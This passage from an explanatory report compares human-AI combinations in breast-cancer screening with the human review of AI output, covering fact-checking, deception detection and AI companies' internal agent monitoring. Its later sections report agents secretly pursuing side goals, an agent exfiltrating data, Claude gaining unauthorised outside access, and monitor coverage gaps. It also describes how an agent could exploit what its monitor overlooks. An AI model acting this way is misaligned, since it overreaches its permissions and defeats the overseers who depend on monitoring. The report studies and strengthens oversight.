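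Danish data show how well two human readers with arbitration perform without AI. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) covers 257,671 screenings. First readers detected 63.7% of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. Adding a second reader and arbitration raised detection to 73.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The second reader finds more cancers, as under the either-rule, and arbitration removes the extra false alarms. Kühl and colleagues found that Danish arbitrators flagged 91% of the cancers that reached them and cleared about half of the healthy women. A human-AI pair therefore has to be measured against two human readers with arbitration, who already do much better than one reader.

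Follow-up reveals interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, but not all of them are misses. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%).

### Older computer-aided detection

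US regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998 (Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues, 2025, *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*). The software marked suspicious spots, and a radiologist looked at the marks and made the decision. More than 83% of US facilities adopted it (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*), but studies of US practice led by Joshua Fenton and Constance Lehman found little or no benefit. In a British trial, replacing one of the two human readers with the software led to more recalls.

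False marks may explain much of this. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites a British study in which the older software made 1.59 false marks per case. If 8 women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer, that is about 200 false marks for every cancer. The Google AI that Warren and colleagues tested made 0.12 per case, or about 15 per cancer.

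### Replacing one of the two readers

Replacing one of the two readers with an AI halves the initial human readings. Sharma and colleagues simulated this on 275,900 past screenings from Britain and Hungary. They paired the first reader's original verdict with the AI's, so no reader saw the AI's output. At the British sites, the pair found 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.8 for two human readers, and recalled the same share of women. Across all sites, the share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the human workload would still fall by 30% to 45%.

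For their simulation, Sharma and colleagues had to assume what arbitrators would have done with cases they never saw. If the AI flagged a mammogram that both readers had cleared, the simulation used the second reader's verdict, which was to clear it. The AI could therefore never add a cancer that both readers had missed. It flagged 111 interval cancers, but only 27 of them led to a simulated recall.

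Elhakim and colleagues replaced the first reader with an AI, again without anyone seeing its output. Where no arbitration had taken place, they assumed, much more generously, that a simulated arbitrator would be as accurate as the real ones. With the AI's threshold set to match the first readers' false-alarm rate, this arrangement found 1,522 cancers, compared with 1,509 for double reading. It missed 66 cancers that screening had found but found 79 interval cancers. Recalls stayed level, while arbitrations rose by 38%. A looser threshold raised the total to 1,555 cancers, but with 25% more recalls and 78% more arbitrations.

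The real arbitrators achieved their high detection rate on cases that at least one radiologist had found suspicious. Cancers that only an AI flags are probably harder to see, so arbitrators would probably accept fewer of them.

Warren and colleagues tested this with real arbitrators. Twenty-two readers from the British screening programme arbitrated 8,732 cases in pairs, drawn from 45,602 past screenings. They saw the AI's marks and the human readers' verdicts. The women had 371 cancers that doctors found only later, between screening rounds or at the next round. Before arbitration, two human readers had flagged 51 of these cancers, and one reader plus the AI had flagged 124. After arbitration, the figures were 21 and 31, so the advantage of pairing a reader with the AI fell from 73 cancers to 10.

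Arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged, including those found at the original screening. They often had good reasons. The AI had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 cancers whose location was known. Arbitrators also dismissed 2,307 of the AI's false alarms, about 25 for each dismissed cancer, and recalling all these women would have more than doubled the recall rate. Three-quarters of the dismissed cancers were in women with earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. Arbitrators may have cleared some of these women because they saw no change since the earlier images.

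Assumptions about arbitration can therefore determine the result of a simulation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which the same version of Google's AI replaced the second reader and detection rose by 17.7%. With the real arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study, detection rose by about 3%, which could be due to chance. The two studies used different sets of mammograms, which may account for some of the gap.

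ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, didn't have to simulate arbitration. Two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram, and the radiologists did not see the AI's output while reading. A consensus meeting considered cases that the AI flagged even if neither radiologist had, and the women it recalled had real tests. Altobelli and colleagues give the number of cancers each combination found:

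| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI found 19 cancers that neither radiologist flagged, and missed 23 that at least one of them flagged. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist and the AI recalled 4% fewer women. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reports that this pair also sent 21% fewer cases to the consensus meeting. In Sharma and colleagues' simulation, arbitrations nearly quadrupled, partly because of the AI's threshold. At the British sites, the AI flagged about 10% of healthy women, while first readers flagged 3% to 5%.

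ScreenTrustCAD does not establish synergy between the radiologist and the AI. The AI alone led to the recall of 1.55% of women, compared with 2.80% when one radiologist also read the mammograms. Adding the radiologist detected 15 more cancers, but the AI alone might have detected as many if its threshold had been lowered to give the same recall rate.

### Adding a third reader

A programme with enough money can keep both human readers and add the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on this arrangement for 15,356 women at six German sites. Radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's output, but could see it at the consensus meeting. The two human readers found 105 cancers, and the AI's flags led to 10 more, an increase of 9.5%.

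Finding those 10 cancers required 861 extra consensus cases (61% more) and 149 extra recalls (22% more). About one in 15 of the extra recalls revealed a cancer, compared with one in seven of the recalls from double reading.

Nine of the 10 were invasive, and all nine had features typical of slow-growing tumours. Some might never have harmed the women; doctors call finding such cancers overdiagnosis. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. The numbers are small, but these misses may be a reason to keep the human readers.

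Lehnen and colleagues also estimated the results of pairing one average radiologist with the AI. That pair would have found about 110 cancers with 704 recalls, compared with 115 cancers and 838 recalls for two radiologists and the AI. The second radiologist therefore helped find about five more cancers, but also added 134 recalls and an extra reading of every mammogram.

### Showing readers the AI's output

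MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a randomised trial of 105,915 Swedish women. The AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on mammograms that scored 8 or more. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

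*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a trial in which screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not rise significantly. The trial changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the AI's marks on the mammograms.

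Detecting more cancers is useful only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore compared interval cancers in the two groups. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP) reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 100 interval cancers of any type.

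The detection rate, counting interval cancers as misses, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This difference was statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the group without AI, 1.76 per 1,000 women, its detection rate would still have been about 78%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have appeared at later screenings, and some might never have caused symptoms.

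Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe two features of the AI software used in PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women. The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal, and radiologists could see this tag before reading. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist then judged the mammogram normal, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

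With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalls fell slightly, from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000. These figures depend on a statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose when to use the software and often preferred it for mammograms tagged as normal. The unadjusted figures were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000 women, with 44.5 and 38.4 recalls. Several checks supported the adjustment, but PRAIM is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have spread.

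In the British GEMINI study, readers saw the AI's output even later. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI used on mammograms from 10,889 women in Scotland. Readers saw its output only if it flagged a woman whom routine double reading and any arbitration had already cleared. They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, raising detection by 10.4% and recalls by 11.3%. Arbitrators had previously cleared four of those 11 women.

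### What happens to the extra flags

An extra flag leads to an extra detection only if people act on it. In three of these studies, people reviewed the AI's flags on mammograms that human readers had cleared, and could recall the women for tests:

| Study | Flags reviewed per 1,000 women | Share recalled | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehnen and colleagues | 56 | 17% | 0.7 |
| GEMINI | 124 | 4% | 1.0 |
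| PRAIM | 9 | 24% | 0.8 |

PRAIM found a similar number of cancers with far fewer reviews, probably because its alert had a much stricter threshold. The comparison somewhat favours PRAIM, because an alert appeared when one radiologist had cleared the mammogram, even if the other had flagged it. Some of its 204 cancers might therefore have been found without the alert. Eisemann and colleagues say that all of them would have been missed, but their published counts do not establish this.

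Nobody yet knows how many of the dismissed flags were correct. PRAIM's radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and rejected 1,156, and GEMINI's readers dismissed 1,290 flags. Both research groups plan to check for later cancers. Until then, Warren and colleagues provide the best estimate. Their AI had flagged roughly 105 of the cancers that doctors found only later, and arbitrators had dismissed the flags for 80 of them.

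Warren and colleagues suggest several ways to help arbitrators recognise correct flags. The AI could make fewer false marks, use earlier mammograms, and show its confidence in each mark and the kind of abnormality it found. Readers could also learn which of their past decisions were wrong. Only 1 of 21 readers trusted the AI more than moderately by the end of the study, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcium deposits.

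### Which arrangement works best?

Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies with about a million screenings. They divided the studies by how each used AI, and compared the results with standard reading. A ratio of 1 means no change:

| Use of AI | Cancers found (95% interval) | Recalls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Decides how many people read, if any | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Replaces one reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
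| Shows marks during reading | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |

Each study compared AI with standard reading in its own programme, but the rows draw on different studies, so the differences between them could come from the AI systems, the thresholds or the countries. For example, the rise in recalls in the second row comes largely from a German simulation that recalled every woman flagged by either the AI or the reader, without arbitration. The third row includes only two studies, one from Spain and one from the US, and each compared AI with standard reading in different groups of women.

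The analysis also misreports its largest study, a simulation by Sharma and colleagues. It lists 2,683 cancers found with AI and 2,792 without, but these are two inconsistent totals that the Sharma paper gives for all the cancers in the data, including those that screening missed. The correct ratio of cancers found with AI to those found without it is about 0.98, not 0.96, so the error probably changes the average very little.

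A few studies tested several arrangements on the same women, which makes the comparison fairer. In a Swedish simulation with 14,772 women, two radiologists found 127 cancers and recalled 532 women. When the AI cleared the lowest-scoring mammograms and two people read the rest, they found 121 cancers and recalled 415 women. With the AI in place of one reader, screening found 120 cancers and recalled about 560 women. Using the AI to select which mammograms people read therefore worked better here than replacing a reader with it, but this could not have found extra cancers because the AI only removed cases from human review.

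GEMINI combined two uses of AI. In a simulation, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a mammogram was clear. The combined results also included 11 cancers that human reviewers found during live screening by checking mammograms the AI had flagged. Compared with double reading, the combination found 10.4% more cancers with almost the same number of recalls, and cut human readings by up to 31%. A programme could therefore use some of the time saved on clear cases to check for cancers that both readers may have missed.

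These studies don't settle whether readers should see the AI's output. MASAI and PRAIM showed readers the output and had the largest gains among the big prospective studies, 29% and 18%. ScreenTrustCAD and the German third-reader study hid it from first readers and gained between 4% and 10%. But the confidence intervals overlap, and MASAI and PRAIM also differ from the others in many other ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives an average for three prospective studies but advises against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

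### What carries over to other monitoring

People who review AI agents' work probably dismiss correct flags too, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with flawed training environments. An organisation could copy PRAIM by showing reviewers a few high-confidence alerts after they clear a transcript. It could also copy Warren and colleagues by replaying old cases with known outcomes and counting how many correct flags reviewers reject.

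Mammograms are also unusually stable, showing the same views of the same organ year after year. Even so, Google's AI needed a new threshold when hospitals tried it on current cases. In GEMINI, the AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in earlier data from the same site, possibly because the X-ray machines' software had changed. AI agents and their tasks change much faster, so a threshold or an estimate of shared errors could go out of date within months.

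Breast-screening results can't show how well an AI monitor and a human reviewer would together detect an agent that is trying to hide its behaviour, because tumours do not adapt to the detector. Such an agent might learn what its monitor overlooks, or write a transcript that looks harmless to both the monitor and the reviewer.

Cancer also tends to become apparent eventually, and a biopsy can determine whether a recalled woman has it. A flaw that an agent hides in code may never be found, and a reviewer who suspects one may have no equally decisive test.

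## What has been found when AI output is the thing under review?

Reviewers who doubt an AI's work rarely have a test that would settle whether it is correct, so researchers study the review of AI output mostly on cases with known answers, such as sentences that trained fact-checkers have already labelled.

An early example is CriticGPT, a language model that OpenAI researchers trained in 2024 to point out bugs in code written by other models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) recounts that reviewers with CriticGPT's help did better than reviewers alone (augmentation), but no better than CriticGPT alone (no synergy). However, critics like this tend to report more nonexistent bugs as they report more real ones. Reviewers who removed the false reports and kept the real ones would improve on CriticGPT without finding any bugs themselves, but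 a comparison that counted only real bugs would not show this improvement.

### Sending doubtful facts to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did achieve synergy in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

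The researchers tested a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained what the quotes implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached that verdict, so it was 50% for an even split and 100% when all valid runs agreed.

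They also had 475 online workers rate the same sentences without AI. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote of the five or six workers who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%), and the AI was right 87.7%.

The AI was much less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority vote. Letting the workers decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is a simple form of learning to defer that uses one confidence threshold instead of a trained rule.

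The gain of 1.6 points amounts to about 30 more correct answers. At the workers' average speed, that is about two hours of rating per extra correct answer. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably overstates the gain a little, although a range of other thresholds would also have beaten the AI.

### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help workers with the sentences it was unsure about. They showed different parts of its output to nine groups of workers, while a tenth group worked without help. The AI was worse than the workers on these sentences, so it was not obvious that its output would be useful.

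The table shows how often individual workers were right on the 280 sentences. The 45% and the error correlations (φ) follow from the other published figures.

| What workers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All | φ with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.10 |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 0.17 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.44 |

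Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on two in five of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Workers who saw only the search results and quotes gained 8 points when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong. Only this kind of help made workers significantly more accurate overall.

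One likely reason is that the AI could find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The quotes were copied word for word from real pages, so they could help a worker even when the AI's verdict was wrong. Workers who saw only quotes also had to reach their own conclusion, while those who saw the AI's reasoning had to find the flaw in a finished argument.

The other groups help narrow down what caused the over-reliance. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also made workers less accurate when the AI was wrong, even without reasoning. With the verdict alone, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Search results without selected quotes made no difference, so the AI's selection of quotes seems to have been useful. Showing workers two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help either, perhaps because there was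 so much to read.

Workers over-relied on the AI even though the tool included a warning that the AI's output could be misleading. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered to double workers' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Even with this incentive, workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on its errors than workers without help.

The best kind of help also depends on which cases reach people. If the effects in the table were the same for sentences the AI gets right 90% of the time, the full output would raise workers' accuracy by about 12 points and the quotes by about 7. But workers who saw the full output would still be right only 82% of the time, so the AI should decide those sentences without them. The cases worth sending to people are the ones the AI often gets wrong, and quotes work best on those.

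### How much did the evidence add?

Jain and colleagues ran the quotes version again with enough workers to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the workers had no help.

Practice probably explains some of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% used ratings from the first experiment, while the 91.3% came from a later one that was open to everyone who had already taken part. The groups in the table worked at the same time, so comparing them is fairer. In that comparison, quotes raised a single worker's accuracy by 6 points on the 280 sentences, or about 0.9 points over all 1,918.

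A third round of experiments, with a more practised pool of workers, supports this explanation. Single workers without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 doubtful sentences, their accuracy rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, so practice helped about as much as the quotes did earlier. Some of the rise may also be due to weaker workers dropping out.

The quotes no longer made a significant difference to these workers. Seeing everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, with overall accuracy of 90.3% when they had no help, 90.5% when they saw quotes and 88.9% when they saw everything.

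Perhaps the experienced workers had learned to find the same evidence themselves, so the AI's quotes added little. An organisation that tests a review tool on new staff should therefore test it again once they have experience, because the tool may have become useless or harmful by then.

### Harder judgments

Facts are unusually easy to check because a web page can often confirm or refute them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on a wider range of tasks, from exam questions to transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging their work. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote of three to five online workers was right 49.9% of the time. Routing by confidence reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone, which could easily be due to chance.

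People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so always choosing the better answer would have given about 78% accuracy. But on the deception-detection tasks, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, so it gave a router no useful basis for choosing which of those cases to send to people.

Xu and colleagues also tried showing workers the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where it was least confident. This raised the workers' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the AI alone scored 37.7%. Nearly all the clear improvement came where the AI was right.

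Shi and colleagues then assembled 3,957 items on which both people and AI make many mistakes. Some required judging whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether an agent's transcript was suspicious, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Others were questions about facts or culture. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers, with three workers judging each item under each kind of help.

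Without help, the workers' majority answer was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time. Always picking the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right about 63% of the time, and always choosing correctly between it and the workers would have scored 76.6%. More capable models have since replaced both models.

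The workers' errors correlated less with a model's errors (φ = 0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (φ = 0.60). The workers were therefore better partners for Sonnet than Gemini was, although Gemini was slightly more accurate. On seven of the eight datasets, the workers corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

An overlap of 0.41 still considerably limits the gain from combining the workers with Sonnet. If their errors had been independent, picking the right answer whenever either had it would have reached 87%. Differences in difficulty between the datasets explain little of the overlap, since on their own they would produce a φ of only about 0.07. People and models must often have found the same items hard within a dataset.

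Errors overlapped less on the task closest to real monitoring, which used 106 transcripts of agents that may have been secretly pursuing a second goal. Sonnet was right on 69% of them and the workers on about 61%. Always picking the correct answer when either had it would have reached 85%. These figures imply a correlation between their errors (φ) of about 0.13, though with so few transcripts the true value could be anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.31. Some labels are also doubtful. Shi and colleagues found a transcript in which the agent had smuggled out data, yet the answer "suspicious" was marked wrong. The label seems to have recorded whether the agent's secret task succeeded.

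### Different errors or different thresholds?

Some of the disagreement between people and AI comes from how readily each flags a case. On one group of household-robot tasks, workers refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that the workers accepted. But the workers also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that they accepted. The workers were more inclined to refuse in general, so an organisation might get some of the same benefit by making Sonnet more cautious.

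The roles were reversed when the task was to spot deceptive reports about insider trading. Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that the workers cleared, and the workers wrongly flagged 2 that Sonnet cleared. Sonnet also caught 4 deceptive reports that the workers missed. Flagging everything that either the AI or the workers flag would therefore mainly add detections on the robot tasks and false alarms on the trading reports.

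On the robot tasks, the workers caught 20 unsafe instructions that Gemini missed, and Gemini caught 8 that the workers missed. The workers wrongly refused 14 safe instructions that Gemini accepted, and Gemini wrongly refused 13 that the workers accepted. Since these two numbers are nearly equal, a greater willingness to refuse can't explain why the workers caught more. They seem to have noticed dangers that Gemini did not.

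### Help that makes people repeat the AI's errors

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, workers saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument. The answers were in random order, and Sonnet's confidence was hidden. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Workers could change those answers and had to supply the rest.

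The table compares the workers' majority vote with the model that helped them. The φ values and the last column for workers with help follow from the published accuracies.

| Model and help | Workers' accuracy | On the model's errors | φ | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 62.5% | 36.7% | 0.39 | 78.0% |
| Sonnet, candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 0.62 | 72.4% |
| Gemini, no help | 62.5% | 36.2% | 0.41 | 76.6% |
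| Gemini, smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 0.68 | 71.4% |

With Gemini's help, workers became 2 points more accurate, but the best score they and Gemini could reach together fell by 5 points. The workers' errors had come to overlap with Gemini's at least as much as a second model's would. An organisation that measured only the workers' accuracy would still conclude that the help was working.

The workers also detected fewer dangers when they had help. Among detailed plans for the household robot, they rejected 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. With help, they wrongly rejected fewer of the safe plans.

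These comparisons are observational, because the researchers collected each kind of rating in a separate study and their records do not show that they assigned workers at random. Only 11 people supplied the unaided answers about the robot, so a few unusually careful workers could have raised that score. Neither assistant could search the web, although the AI could when it answered factual questions on its own. On the factual questions, candidate answers lowered the workers' accuracy by 26 points, possibly because some workers accepted a wrong answer Sonnet gave from memory instead of looking up the question.

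Even so, the drop on the AI's errors is probably at least partly real. It was 16 points with candidate answers and 14 with smaller questions. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, where the groups worked at the same time, workers who saw quotes, reasoning and a verdict lost about 16 points.

The arguments for the wrong answers seem to have been persuasive. The deception tasks asked whether a message was deceptive. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on its list was right, workers who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, even though they could not see which answer Sonnet preferred. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

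In one of these cases, a chatbot answered a user's question about eating disorders as if the user were male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three workers who had no help correctly called the second message deceptive. Sonnet's argument for "not deceptive" was that the chatbot had truthfully admitted it didn't know, and two of the three workers who saw the list chose "not deceptive".

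Gemini's smaller questions left workers little to do. It had already filled in 96% of the answers on the cultural questions, so most workers only reviewed its work. Xu and colleagues had found a different problem with an earlier version, which did not improve deception detection. The AI split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but included no question about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

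### Why did routing mostly fail?

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, model and type of help. On average, routing scored 0.3 points below whichever was better, the workers or the model. Even this result overstates how well routing performs, because it uses the routing rule that did best on the test data for each combination.

Combining the two sometimes helped slightly, though the average doesn't show it. For Sonnet and workers without help, the simplest rule was to compare how closely Sonnet's five answers agreed with how closely the three workers agreed, and follow the more consistent side. Across all test items, this rule was 0.9 points more accurate than Sonnet alone, while a perfect choice between the two would have been 12 points more accurate.

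When Sonnet and the workers disagreed, the workers were right 45% of the time, so always siding with them would have made the result worse. To achieve synergy, a router has to pick out disagreements in which the workers are right more often than wrong, and the available confidence scores could not do this reliably. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 73% of the time, and Gemini's was higher 68% of the time.

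The routers did worst on the tasks that matter most for safety. Shi and colleagues compared a router that used consistency with two that asked a language model to read each question and decide who should answer it. On the robot, deception and agent-transcript tasks, about 59% of the useful human corrections were missed by all three routers, compared with 3% or 4% on the other tasks. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that the workers could have corrected, and a router that relies on consistency would never send those cases to a person.

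### Why the results differ

The results of Jain and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues agree better when the tasks are similar. On factual questions, routing between Sonnet and unaided workers raised accuracy from 81% to about 86%, a larger gain than for Gemini's sentences. Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 89% on the same questions, and adding workers made no significant difference. Switching from Sonnet to Gemini 3 Flash would therefore have raised accuracy more than adding workers to Sonnet did.

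The task explains part of the difference. People who doubt a fact can look for evidence that the AI didn't find, but when they judge whether a message is honest, they usually have only the text that the AI has already read. The AI's confidence also seems to be a better guide to its accuracy on facts than on honesty. The fact-checking AI was right on about 92% of the sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, compared with 60.5% below it.

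Whether combining people and AI helps depends less on their overall skill than on whether the AI's confidence identifies cases where people are better. Shi and colleagues compared people and models of nearly equal accuracy, which should have favoured combining them. In the DeepMind experiments, the AI was clearly better overall, but combining succeeded because the AI's confidence identified a group of sentences on which people were better. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the AI was 19 points better overall and its confidence was a poor guide, so routing unsurprisingly added almost nothing.

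The kind of help probably matters too. In the DeepMind experiments, the most successful help was search results and quotes without a conclusion. Both kinds of help in the later study suggested answers, and neither used a web search, so the later results don't show that evidence alone would fail on deception or agent transcripts. A monitor could, for example, highlight the most important commands without labelling them suspicious or benign. The selection would still influence reviewers, so an organisation would need to test whether they miss misbehaviour elsewhere in the transcript.

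All three studies used online workers who were not experts in the tasks. Security engineers reading code, or staff who know what an agent's task should involve, might correct more of the AI's errors. They might also overlap with the AI differently, so an organisation can't assume that a φ of 0.41 applies to its own reviewers.

### Monitoring inside AI companies

Companies that monitor their own agents have published much less about how human and AI errors overlap. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system OpenAI disclosed in March 2026. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking read each agent's conversation, reasoning and actions within 30 minutes of a session ending, and sent suspicious cases to people. Over five months, it reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests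 by OpenAI staff, and no real session triggered the highest level.

The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately, and others that nobody had reported. GovAI objects that employees may report only the obvious cases. Even if the reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour, a small number of them would prove little. If there had been 20 reports, for example, a monitor that flagged all 20 could still miss up to 14% of misbehaviour.

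Capture-recapture would do no better, because the monitor found everything the employees found, so the method would estimate that the monitor had missed nothing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. The number of alerts also doesn't show how often human reviewers dismissed a correct one.

A monitor can also miss sessions because it never reads them. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitoring, according to IT Brief UK. In the summer of 2026, one researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks inside the company examining the monitoring system. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that METR estimated coverage at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent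 traffic. The two figures may cover different traffic, since OpenAI's referred to coding agents.

Coverage gaps of that size would matter more than small differences between monitors. A monitor that detects 90% of the misbehaviour in the traffic it reads would detect 68% of all misbehaviour at 75% coverage and 85% at 94% coverage, assuming misbehaviour is equally common in the unread traffic. Reviewers who see only the monitor's alerts can't catch misbehaviour in that unread traffic. Employees might notice some of it in their own work, which is a reason to keep their reports as a separate source.

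*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) also reports several previously unknown weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already changing it. OpenAI has since told METR that it fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but METR has not checked this. Overlap measured on ordinary cases may not hold if the system under review adapts to its reviewers.

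*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident that the company found by accident after its initial search had missed it. Anthropic first had AI agents search for transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during security tests. Its scan of about 141,000 transcripts revealed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set that the search had missed, and that set contained a fourth incident. The larger search of 481 million transcripts followed. One chance discovery isn't enough to estimate how many incidents remain undetected.

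METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that deals with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the unpublished version of the risk report made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

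The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report, so it did not independently measure the monitor or the people who read its alerts.
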